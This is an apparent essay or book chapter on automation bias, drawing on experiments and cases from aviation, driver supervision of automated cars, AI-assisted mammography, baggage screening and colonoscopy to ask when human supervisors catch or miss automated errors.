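In an experiment published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether an automated aid makes people less watchful by comparing people who had one with people who did not. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a target centred while watching a map and four gauges, and pressed a button when something happened on the map or a gauge. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The researchers told these students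 that the aid could be wrong but that the map and gauges were always right.

Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The table shows the average number of events each group handled correctly.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
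| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while the others missed only 3% of the same events. They also followed 65% of the wrong instructions. Only one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six. (The two groups' scores on these last six events are not a fair contest, because students without the aid had no wrong instruction to resist.)

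Even so, the aid improved performance overall. It raised the share of correct responses by about 13 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by about 52 points when it was wrong. The gains and losses would have canceled out if the aid had been wrong about one event in five (13 × 0.8 = 52 × 0.2), assuming that students relied on it in the same way and that every event mattered equally. But in a real cockpit, one unnecessary engine shutdown can matter more than dozens of slow button presses.

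The students followed the aid even though they thought it made more errors than it did, and they did not check it enough to catch its errors. It announced 94% of events, but they guessed 81% on average, and they underestimated the accuracy of its instructions by about as much. Students who thought it gave wrong instructions more often had followed fewer of those instructions, but that may be because people who catch errors remember them.

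Skitka's group then tried several remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Adding a second crew member made no detectable difference, although the co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to work on. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction did not help either, and students told that they must verify instructions did not do significantly better than those told only that they could. Students taught about the two kinds of error followed 43% of the wrong instructions, compared with 64% after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. As in the simulated life-support system, people found it easier to check a specific message than to keep watching for a missing one.

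### Reading the world and checking the displays

Mosier argues that such errors occur because automation has changed the kind of thinking that flying requires. She borrows two terms from the psychologist Kenneth Hammond. Correspondence is how well a judgement matches the world, and coherence is whether the information behind it is consistent. Early airmail pilots needed correspondence because they followed railway tracks and judged height, distance and weather by eye. Each cue was uncertain, but there were many, and practice made pilots better at combining them. An experienced pilot can still look out of the window and see when to start descending.

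A modern cockpit replaces most of those uncertain cues with precise readings. Each reading is highly reliable, but its meaning may depend on the automation's mode and on what other displays show. Pilots must check that all of this information is consistent, which Mosier argues takes analysis. Analytical judgements are usually exact but occasionally very wrong, whereas intuitive ones tend to be slightly off.

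In 1992, an Airbus A320 crashed into a mountain near Strasbourg, France. The crew apparently meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in another mode, in which the same setting, −33, meant a descent of 3,300 feet a minute. Nothing about the number itself looked wrong. At 140 knots, a 3.3-degree descent is only about 820 feet a minute, so the setting made the aircraft descend about four times as fast as the crew would have expected at that speed.

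Mosier partly blames designers for this problem, because they present data as pictures and colours, which encourage a quick glance, and bury the details a pilot needs to check. She calls the result "apparent intuitiveness, real analysis". Her view that intuition is ineffective in an electronic cockpit seems to conflict with the ecological displays that Vicente and Rasmussen proposed for control rooms, which make a fault visible at a glance. Both can be right if the display makes the comparison for the pilot. With a picture of the aircraft's altitude, the pilot must still work out whether it agrees with the plan. A line drawn over the terrain to show where the current setting will take the aircraft would have exposed the error at Strasbourg.

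Pilots change how they think to suit the problem. Jacobson and Mosier studied incident reports in 2004 and found that pilots tended to react to patterns when they met other aircraft in good visibility, but cross-checked their instruments when equipment failed. In a later experiment, pilots who received conflicting information took longer and checked more. Time pressure made their search less thorough, so they missed relevant information and diagnosed the problem less accurately. Pilots may therefore have too little time for the analysis an emergency requires.

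### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigation authority, the BEA, traces the accident to ice crystals that probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The captain had left the cockpit to rest about eight minutes before the blockage, leaving two co-pilots in charge.

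| Time after the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The pilot flying took control and raised the nose. A stall warning sounded briefly twice, and the speed on the left display fell from about 275 knots to 60. |
| 11 seconds | The other pilot said "we've lost the speeds", and later told him several times to descend. |
| 31 seconds | The left display became correct again, at 223 knots. |
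| 46 seconds | The stall warning began to sound continuously. The pilot flying applied full power and raised the nose. |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain came back. Seconds later the speed readings became invalid and the warning stopped. |
| About 2 minutes 10 seconds | The pilot flying lowered the nose. The speeds became valid and the warning returned. |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hit the sea. |

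A wing stalls, losing lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle (the angle of attack). Pilots recover by lowering the nose. The aircraft was flying safely when the autopilot disconnected. The pilot's inputs, not the false speed readings, caused the stall by making the aircraft climb and lose speed.

At the end, Air France Flight 447 was falling at about 10,900 feet a minute and moving forward at about the same speed (107 knots), so it was travelling downwards at about 45 degrees while its nose pointed 16 degrees up. Ignoring wind, its angle of attack was about 61 degrees. The continuous stall warning had begun at about 6 degrees. None of the three pilots connected the high nose, the engine power and the rapid loss of height in time. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, the stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and the pilots never mentioned it.

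Much of this supports Mosier's argument. The displays disagreed, and the crew needed to find out which to believe. BEA also found that the sequence of failure messages on the cockpit screen did not help the crew diagnose the blocked probes or identify the right procedure. One pilot read the messages out in no clear order while the other struggled to control the aircraft. But the stall warning was a valid cue with a standard response and required no comparison of displays, and the crew still did not act on it.

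The brief stall warnings at the start may have made later ones less believable, because they came just as other readings were obviously false. Later, the warning became misleading. It stopped when the stall was so deep that the speed readings became invalid, and it came back when the pilot correctly lowered the nose. In Hogarth's terms, the pilot was in a wicked environment for those few minutes. The recordings don't show whether he drew the wrong lesson, since he did not say why he moved the controls as he did.

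All three pilots had flown many hours, but those hours hadn't given them the experience they needed. The pilot flying had 2,936 hours in total. In the previous six months he had made only 16 landings in 368 hours, because long flights are mostly spent cruising on autopilot. Each of the three had practised a flight with unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the latest training season. RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, reported that the BEA had earlier found the crew lacked the training to deal with this hazard, a finding Air France rejected. The BEA and Air France could both be right, because practising a procedure after an instructor has announced the fault does not teach a pilot to recognise it at night in turbulence.

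After losing the autopilot, the crew had to fly a more difficult aircraft with poor information. Some of the remaining automation may also have misled them, as the false message did in the engine-fire experiment. The flight director, which shows pilots how to steer using bars on the display, disappeared and came back during the emergency, and at times its bars indicated that the nose should go up. BEA lists this among the reasons the crew may have believed their actions were right. AVweb adds that Airbus and Air France already knew the probes had deficiencies and had begun fitting new ones two days before the crash.

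### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Designers can hide this difficulty by assuming that a crew will recognise a fault at once. The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic system, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor measured too steep an angle of attack. Two of these aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, after a sensor gave false readings and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crashes killed 346 people.

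*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigation agency NTSB, examined what Boeing had expected of pilots. Following official guidance, the company assumed they would easily recognise an unwanted movement and take "immediate action" to correct it. If pilots used the trim switches to bring the nose back up while the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS would push it down again after five seconds.

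Boeing tested this assumption in a simulator, but it moved the tail surface directly instead of simulating a faulty sensor. The test pilots therefore felt the nose go down without the alerts a failed sensor would have caused. In the accidents, the control column shook to warn of a stall, and the crews had alerts about conflicting airspeeds and altitudes. Boeing had tested whether pilots could correct a fault with little else happening, but the real crews first had to find it among several symptoms.

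The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect pilots. None of the three crews who met the fault responded as the company had assumed. One crew, on the Indonesian aircraft's previous flight, landed safely. After several nose-down movements, the captain switched off the electric trim, which moved the tail surface. When he switched it back on, the problem returned almost immediately, so he switched it off for good. This gave him clear feedback that the alerts had not provided. AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms* notes that the agency did not analyse the accident pilots' actions, so its criticism is of Boeing's assumption, not of how well they flew.

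### Which flying skills fade

AeroSafety World (2010) surveyed pilots' comments and found widespread complaints that automation was eroding their ability to fly by hand. One pilot wrote that he had become more of a system monitor and had to force himself to stay engaged. These complaints are good evidence of how pilots feel about the job, but not of which skills they have lost.

Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots' Performance* (2014) describes a study by NASA psychologist Stephen Casner and several colleagues. Sixteen airline pilots flew routine and non-routine flights in a Boeing 747-400 simulator while testers varied the automation, introduced failures and graded them. The pilots' hand-eye skills had lasted well, but their thinking skills, such as keeping track of where the aircraft was, had suffered more. Casner compared the manual skills to tying shoes or riding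 a bicycle, which people rarely forget once learned thoroughly.

This differs from Bainbridge's expectation that physical skills would fade along with knowledge. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* notes that airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand occasionally to maintain their skills. If Casner is right, hand-flying with every navigation display switched on mainly exercises the skill that is least likely to fade. Pilots would also need to practise working out their position and diagnosing faults without help.

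The test was small and measured pilots only once, so it could not track how a skill declined. Even hand-flying skills that last don't help much in conditions a pilot has rarely experienced. In the first seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the pilot flying Air France 447 moved the stick almost from one side to the other. He may never have had enough practice to learn to control a large aircraft by hand at 35,000 feet, rather than having lost the skill.

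### Practising surprise

Pilots regularly practise for emergencies in simulators, but often know which emergency is coming. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) gave 18 airline pilots three standard emergencies, once in the familiar form used in training and once unexpectedly. The pilots responded appropriately and in much the same way to the familiar versions, but their responses to the unexpected ones were less appropriate and varied greatly from pilot to pilot. They had learned what to do about each emergency but had much less practice in recognising it.

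In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*, Landman and colleagues (2018) had ten pilots practise responding to control problems in an unpredictable order and in varied circumstances, while another ten practised the same responses in a predictable way. The first group took longer to identify the faults during training, which an instructor could easily have mistaken for poor progress. But they did better in a later surprise scenario where they had to apply what they had learned. The two groups did about equally well in tests without a new surprise, so general flying ability probably does not explain the difference.

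The experiment did not follow the pilots for months or years, and with only ten in each group and one surprise scenario, the size of the benefit is uncertain. But the result is consistent with Kahneman and Klein's conditions, which varied training meets better than repeated drills do. Pilots who always know what is coming get feedback only on their response, while varied training also gives them feedback on their diagnosis. It may also help them with faults their instructors did not foresee, although every simulator scenario is still based on what someone thought might go wrong.

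### Drivers who watch and wait

Drivers get much less training than pilots and usually have less time to respond. A pilot at cruising altitude may have minutes before a crash, as the Air France crew did, while a driver may have two or three seconds. Car makers therefore try to keep drivers looking at the road with their hands on the wheel.

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018), 76 drivers on a test track supervised a Volvo that steered and braked very reliably. After about half an hour, the vehicle in front moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a large rubbish bag, and the Volvo did not react. Twenty-one drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it. Reminders to supervise, given to some of the drivers, kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but neither the reminders nor explicit instructions about the system's limits prevented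 the crashes.

These drivers saw the obstacle but apparently expected the car to handle it, as it had handled everything else, and realised too late that it would not. In signal detection terms, seeing an obstacle was no longer enough evidence for them to act. They also needed a sign that the car was failing, and the only sign was that it had not yet braked.

A driver who waits to see whether an automated car will brake has little time to take over. A car travelling at speed v needs a distance of v² / 2a to stop if it brakes at a constant rate a. Suppose that an automated car normally brakes at 4 metres per second squared and that the hardest possible braking is 8. At 100 km/h, or 27.8 metres per second, the car would normally start braking about 96 metres from a stationary obstacle, and a driver who takes over must brake at full force by 48 metres. She therefore has about 1.7 seconds, the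 time it takes to cover the 48 metres in between, to notice that the car hasn't braked, decide to act and press the pedal. In an ordinary car, she could have started slowing down as soon as she saw the obstacle.

Some drivers may have trusted the researchers more than the car, since people on a test track can reasonably assume that nobody will let them hit something dangerous. This could make the crash rate higher than on a public road, where drivers have more to lose. But the drivers had only half an hour to get used to the system, while people who own such a car may go months without a failure.

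The experiment also shows the limits of eye-tracking cameras, which can detect a driver who is looking at a phone but not one who is looking at an obstacle and waiting for the car to react. Victor and colleagues concluded that designers should either build cars that do not depend on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver must stay actively involved, for example by sharing the steering.

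### Supervised driving on public roads

Many cars now steer, brake and change lanes on ordinary roads while a driver supervises. In October 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving, software that requires constant supervision. The agency had 58 reports of traffic violations, including cars that had run red lights or entered oncoming lanes. It wanted to know, among other things, whether drivers had any warning and enough time to intervene.

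That matters because these mistakes differ from the one on the Volvo track, where the obstacle was visible before the car failed to brake. If a car that has stopped at a red light suddenly pulls away, its movement may be the first sign of trouble, so even an alert, suspicious driver can only react afterwards. Reports to a regulator cannot show how often this happens, because they leave out the distance driven without any problem and most cases in which a driver intervened in time.

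Other drivers stop watching. In 2019, a Tesla driver using the company's older Autopilot system had a fatal crash while reaching for a dropped phone. In August 2025, a Miami jury assigned two-thirds of the blame to the driver and a third to Tesla. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, uses Tesla as a case study of drivers who rely too heavily on automation. Reminders and cameras are a sensible response to such distraction, even though they did not prevent the crashes on the test track.

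Like other supervisors of reliable machines, drivers will get less practice catching mistakes as the software improves. If a car makes one dangerous mistake every 150,000 kilometres, someone who drives 15,000 kilometres a year will encounter one every ten years on average. She will be safer overall than in a car that fails more often, but she will have almost no experience on which to build an intuition about when to take over.

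## Radiologists and baggage screeners who read X-rays with computer aid

Radiologists who screen for breast cancer get far more practice at their task than drivers get at catching a car's mistakes. Many read thousands of mammograms (X-rays of the breast) a year, and they can look at each one for as long as they need. When they find something suspicious, further tests usually settle whether it is cancer. Software now grades or marks many of these images, so the radiologist also has to judge whether the software is right. Experiments have found that radiologists have a genuine, fast intuition about mammograms, but that they often accept a computer's wrong answer.

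### Half a second with a mammogram

Some radiologists say they know an image is abnormal the moment it appears, before they have found anything specific. Evans, Haygood and colleagues (2016) tested this on 49 breast specialists in four experiments, reported in *A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases*. The images came from 120 cases, half normal and half with a subtle abnormality linked to cancer. Each image appeared for half a second. The radiologist then rated how normal it looked and, in most of the experiments, clicked where an abnormality seemed most likely.

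The radiologists' sensitivity (d′) was about 1. Someone with that sensitivity and no bias towards either answer would correctly classify about 69% of abnormal cases and 69% of normal ones. Jeremy Wolfe, one of the researchers, told the Boston radio station WBUR (2016) that radiologists got about 75% right. A d′ of 1 would give roughly that score if radiologists saw a normal and an abnormal image together and had to pick the abnormal one.

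The radiologists could not say where the abnormality was. In the first experiment, 21% of their clicks landed on it, and random clicks would have landed there 18% of the time. But they did better than chance at telling abnormal cases from normal ones, even when they saw only the healthy breast of a woman with cancer in the other one. Even a small patch of tissue without a tumour carried some information, though sensitivity fell to between 0.33 and 0.40. Evans and colleagues concluded that the radiologists were responding to a texture spread through the breast tissue, mostly in its fine detail. The radiologists' ratings of abnormality had almost no relation to breast density, a known risk factor.

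This is a learned skill, since untrained people performed at chance in an earlier study. The radiologists in the first experiment had read an average of 7,650 cases in the previous year. Cancer is present in about 0.3% of screening mammograms, so at that rate they would see about 23 cancers a year, or more than 400 over their 19 years in practice. That may be enough to learn a cue that nobody can describe.

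Later studies looked at mammograms taken before a cancer was diagnosed. Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer*, showed 23 radiologists such images and found that their first impressions carried information even before there were overt signs. Raat, Farr and colleagues (2021), in *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, confirmed that radiologists beat chance but called the signal weak. Giving the radiologists unlimited time did not consistently improve their impressions.

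A weak signal is of little use for diagnosis when cancer is rare. The table applies a d′ of 1 to 10,000 women, 30 of whom have cancer. It compares the result with the figures Evans and colleagues cite for ordinary screening in North America, where radiologists recall about 10% of women and miss 20–30% of cancers.

| How radiologists decide | Women recalled | Cancers found, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
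| Half-second glance, no leaning either way | about 3,100 | 21 |
| Half-second glance, stricter criterion | about 1,000 | 12 |
| Ordinary screening | about 1,000 | 21–24 |

Radiologists who glance at a mammogram, with no bias for or against recalling the woman, find nearly as many cancers as ordinary screening does, but only one in 150 of the women they recall has the disease. If they demanded enough evidence to bring recalls down to the usual level, they would miss more than half of the cancers. Evans and colleagues propose using this first impression as extra evidence, for example in deciding how much to trust a computer's mark on an image.

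### Following a wrong suggestion

A radiologist with this intuition can still be misled by software. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested grade, which the radiologists believed a new AI product had produced. The researchers had simulated the product. They made the first ten suggestions correct so that it would seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that each group graded correctly.

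| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped when the software's suggestions were wrong, but the most experienced group still got more than half of those cases wrong. The three groups performed almost the same when the suggestions were right. A hospital that tested its radiologists only on cases the software handled well would not find out which of them could catch the software's errors.

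The figures don't estimate how many cancers radiologists would miss in practice, because a wrong grade can be only one step from the right one and may not change the patient's care. The experiment also compared correct suggestions with incorrect ones but included no unaided readings, so some of the gap could come from differences between the images. Some trust was also reasonable after ten correct suggestions in a row. Even so, the radiologists had the image in front of them and faced no emergency, so they had a better chance to check than the pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire message.

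A later experiment recorded where radiologists looked. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, their median detection rate for cancers fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that nothing was there. They also looked at those cases less. Part of the harm therefore came before they weighed any evidence, because the AI's all-clear reduced the search that could have revealed the mistake.

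False alarms may be easier for experts to resist. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) describes nine radiologists who looked for bulging arteries in brain scans. When the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23% of readings, compared with 63% without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 63% with or without it. An expert can look exactly where the false mark is and dismiss it if she knows what a normal variation looks like. But each percentage is based on only 30 readings, so the study could easily have missed a small effect on the experts.

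Dratsch suggested several remedies, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), including showing users the probability of each output, making them feel accountable for their decisions, and teaching them how the system reasons. His experiment did not test these remedies, and the simulator study of pilots' accountability found only a correlation.

### Why screening with AI can still find more cancers

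The best evidence on AI in routine breast screening is more encouraging. The Swedish trial MASAI randomly assigned 105,915 women to standard or AI-supported screening between April 2021 and December 2022, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In AI-supported screening, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. The system also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists, according to Lund University, whose researchers led the trial.

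Results published in 2025 showed that screening with AI found 29% more cancers and reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Nordic Life Science's *AI: Fewer missed cancer cases in breast cancer screening* reports that the extra cancers were mainly small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes, and that false positives did not increase.

In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. They did so because finding more cancers at screening does not prove that fewer dangerous ones are missed.

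| | Screening with AI | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to rule out a meaningful increase in interval cancers, and it did. The difference between 82 and 93 is small enough to be chance. The higher share of cancers found at screening is less likely to be chance. However, this share is the number found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it rises whenever screening finds an extra tumour, even one growing too slowly to ever cause trouble. It will take longer to establish how many of the 76 extra cancers were of that kind.

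MASAI does not contradict Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, because the two measured different things. The experiment measured what happens when the computer is wrong, and made it wrong in 30% of the later cases. The trial measured the combined result over all cases, at whatever error rate the real system had. If a radiologist is right in a share R of cases when the suggestion is right and W when it is wrong, and the system errs in a share e of cases, her overall accuracy is

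A = (1 − e) × R + e × W.

The aid raises accuracy above the unaided level U as long as its error rate e is below (R − U) / (R − W). Suppose, to use an invented figure, that all three groups in the experiment would have graded 75% of the mammograms correctly without the aid. The very experienced radiologists would then benefit from any system that erred in fewer than about 20% of cases. The limit would be 11% for the moderately experienced and 8% for the inexperienced. An aid can therefore improve average results even when the people using it are bad at catching its mistakes.

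Radiologists also used the AI differently in the two studies. In the experiment, each image came with a finished grade that they could adopt. In MASAI, the score mainly determined how many radiologists read each mammogram, and those that most needed a second opinion still got one. Pairs of radiologists working without AI missed about a quarter of cancers in this trial, so the AI could cause some new misses and still reduce the total.

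The trial supports screening with AI, at least in a well-run national programme. It is weaker evidence that radiologists supervise the AI well, because its reported results do not include how often they caught a cancer that the system had scored as low risk. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* described it as the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results, so nobody yet knows how much the benefit depends on the Swedish programme or on the particular system.

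### Why people miss rare targets

Baggage screeners have the same difficulty as radiologists, because almost every bag is harmless. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. This happens mainly because searchers demand more evidence before they say a target is present. They also tend to stop looking sooner.

Raising the criterion is partly sensible. If a missed target and a false alarm count as equally bad, the fewest mistakes come from setting the criterion at

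c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′,

where p is the prevalence. The table keeps d′ at 2.3, about what trained screeners achieve in one experiment described below, and changes only the prevalence.

| Share of bags with a target | Best criterion (c) | Targets caught | Harmless bags stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 87% | 13% |
| 10% | 0.96 | 58% | 1.8% |
| 2% | 1.69 | 29% | 0.2% |

The imaginary screener is equally good at telling a gun from a hairdryer in every row. When 2% of bags contain targets, she would miss 14 of the 20 targets in 1,000 bags and stop two harmless bags. If she had kept her criterion at zero, she would miss only two or three targets but stop about 120 harmless bags, making far more mistakes in total.

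An airport would not count those mistakes as equally bad. If missing a weapon is 49 times as bad as searching a harmless bag, the best criterion at a prevalence of 2% returns to zero. Choosing the criterion means deciding how many searches the airport will accept, and that decision should not be left to individual screeners as they get used to seeing few weapons.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 laboratory study, Wolfe and two colleagues found that volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In research published in 2013, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe found the same effect in radiologists. They added 50 cancer cases and 50 normal ones to the ordinary work of a breast-screening service over nine months, and the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same cases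 in a session where half were cancers, they missed 12%.

Another 2013 study by Wolfe's group tested 125 American airport screeners at the end of their training. The screeners first searched three blocks of simulated bags, in which at most 5% contained a threat, without feedback. In the next block, half the bags contained a threat and the screeners got feedback on every answer. Threats were rare again in the final block. The screeners detected more threats in the block where threats were common. They also did better in the last block than in the first three, and were more willing to call a bag dangerous. A short burst of frequent threats may therefore lower the criterion for reporting a threat for a while, although practice could explain some of the improvement. Because the screeners were beginners, the study cannot show how large the effect is after years at a checkpoint.

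Errors by a good detection system are rarer still. Suppose cancer is present in 0.3% of mammograms and an AI system flags 90% of those cases. The cancers it misses make up 0.03% of all mammograms, so a radiologist who reads 7,000 a year would meet about two. If she requires stronger evidence of cancer when the system flags nothing, those two are the cancers she is most likely to miss.

Too many false marks lead to the opposite mistake of trusting the software too little. Evans and colleagues note that older detection software marked so many harmless spots on mammograms that radiologists tended to dismiss its correct marks too, much as nurses come to ignore alarms that are usually false.

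### Artificial threats in real bags

Airports try to counter the rarity of real threats with threat image projection. The X-ray machine's software inserts a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's real bag. The screener does not know in advance which images will contain an artificial threat. If she flags it, a message tells her that the threat was artificial and that she was right. If she lets the bag through, the message tells her that she missed it.

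Software that inserts artificial threats into X-ray images gives a baggage screener feedback she would otherwise lack. When she stops a harmless bag, a colleague opens it and she soon learns of her mistake. When she passes a real weapon, she normally hears nothing, so without artificial threats she could miss many weapons and believe that there had been none. The insertions also make threats more common in the images she sees. If real weapons appear in one bag in 10,000 and the software adds a threat to one in 50, she will see about 200 times as many threats as she would without it.

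The effect of inserted threats on skill is difficult to separate from that of other training. European rules require screeners to spend at least six hours on image-recognition training and testing in every six-month period, so a screener who gets better at spotting inserted threats may have improved because of that training. The evidence for computer-based training is stronger. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019) cites a four-year study of 5,717 screeners in which detection improved quickly over roughly the first 50 hours of training and much more slowly after that. The experiment with newly trained screeners suggests that extra targets with feedback lower the criterion for reporting a threat, and it is reasonable to expect inserted threats to have some of the same effect. That effect may be smaller, though,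 because screeners see only a few insertions per shift, far fewer than in a block where half the bags contain a threat.

Airports can also use inserted threats to measure how well screeners perform, though individual scores based on small numbers of threats are unreliable. A screener who catches 80% of inserted threats in the long run could easily catch anywhere from 65% to 95% of a batch of 30.

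The method cannot prepare screeners for a weapon that is not in the picture library. If the library is small or the inserted images look slightly artificial, screeners may learn to recognise the pictures instead of the threats. They still get no feedback on real weapons they let through. The method also does not automatically teach them where their detection software fails. To teach this, an airport would have to insert threats that the software does not mark, much as trainers exposed people to wrong diagnoses in the simulated life-support system.

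### An aid that helped novices more than screeners

Chavaillaz and colleagues tested how screeners and beginners use an automated detector by asking 30 certified screeners and 31 students to look for guns and knives in X-ray images of cabin baggage. They excluded one student from the analysis for weak performance. Half of each group worked without the detector. The other half could switch freely between no help, a warning that the bag contained a target, and a red frame around the suspected object.

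The aid was right in 75% of cases. It never missed a target, but it sometimes raised a false alarm or drew a frame around a harmless object in a bag that did contain a weapon. The first two columns of results below are measured averages. The last two are approximations calculated from them with the formulas of signal detection theory.

| Group | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) | Targets caught | Harmless bags stopped |
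|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students alone | 1.15 | 0.63 | 48% | 11% |
| Students with the aid | 1.49 | 0.30 | 67% | 15% |
| Screeners alone | 2.29 | 0.43 | 76% | 6% |
| Screeners with the aid | 2.33 | 0.17 | 84% | 9% |

The aid made the students better at telling dangerous bags from harmless ones, but they still did much worse than screeners who had no help. It barely changed the screeners' ability to tell the bags apart, but it made them readier to call a bag dangerous, so they probably caught more targets and raised more false alarms. An airport might welcome that trade, but it could achieve much the same by telling screeners to flag bags more readily.

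Some of the extra catches may also have been lucky. A screener who accepted a frame around a harmless object would still have been correct to flag the bag if it had a weapon elsewhere in it. Participants had to click on the weapon, and those with the aid clicked on the right object in 78% of the bags that contained one, compared with 74% for those without it, which is a smaller gain than the one in targets caught.

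The screeners agreed with 76% of the aid's warnings and 96% of its all-clears, while the students agreed with 58% and 88%. Chavaillaz and colleagues think that the screeners better understood how reliable the aid was, because 76% is close to its actual reliability. The matching percentage does not prove this, because a screener could agree with three-quarters of the warnings and still reject the wrong quarter. The screeners' high sensitivity does show that they could judge most of these bags for themselves, which gave them a way to check the aid.

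The conditions favoured trust in the aid. Because it never missed a weapon, screeners could not miss one by believing its all-clear, whereas believing a false all-clear was the more damaging error in mammography. The researchers also put a target in half the bags, reasoning that prevalence changes how readily screeners report a target but not their sensitivity. This is a fair way to measure sensitivity, but screeners would probably catch a smaller share of targets at a real checkpoint. Guns and knives are also easier to spot than bomb parts, and an aid might help screeners more with harder targets.

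### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Using an aid may affect how well experts later work without it, even if they do not need it today. The clearest attempt to measure this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI systems that mark possible growths on the screen generally raise this rate. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which the rate was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without.

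Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done on days without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

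The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change, and the number of cancers did not clearly change, but both were rare enough that the study could have missed a difference.

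Because this was not an experiment, something other than AI may have caused the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres then took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 over a similar length of time. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, and busier doctors may have hurried. Nobody recorded how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which Zhou considers an important omission. Zhou also points out that it is unclear from the paper whether all the later patients were randomly allocated to examinations without AI.

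Examinations with AI in the later period had a detection rate of 25.3%, also below the 28.4% that doctors had achieved before they had the system. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, but Budzyń and colleagues favour the explanation that the doctors had become worse and the AI made up for only part of the loss. If they are right, randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose skills had already declined from using it. Their data don't show which explanation is correct.

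A change in how the doctors searched could also explain a drop of this kind, and more easily than a loss of skill would. They had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and three months is a short time to forget what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues mention an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when AI was on, and suggest that people used to its help become less focused without it. In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe a gradual reallocation of skill, in which doctors practise a task less once a tool does it reliably and attend to other parts of the examination. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that they had meant the study to generate hypotheses and that the field needed proper trials.

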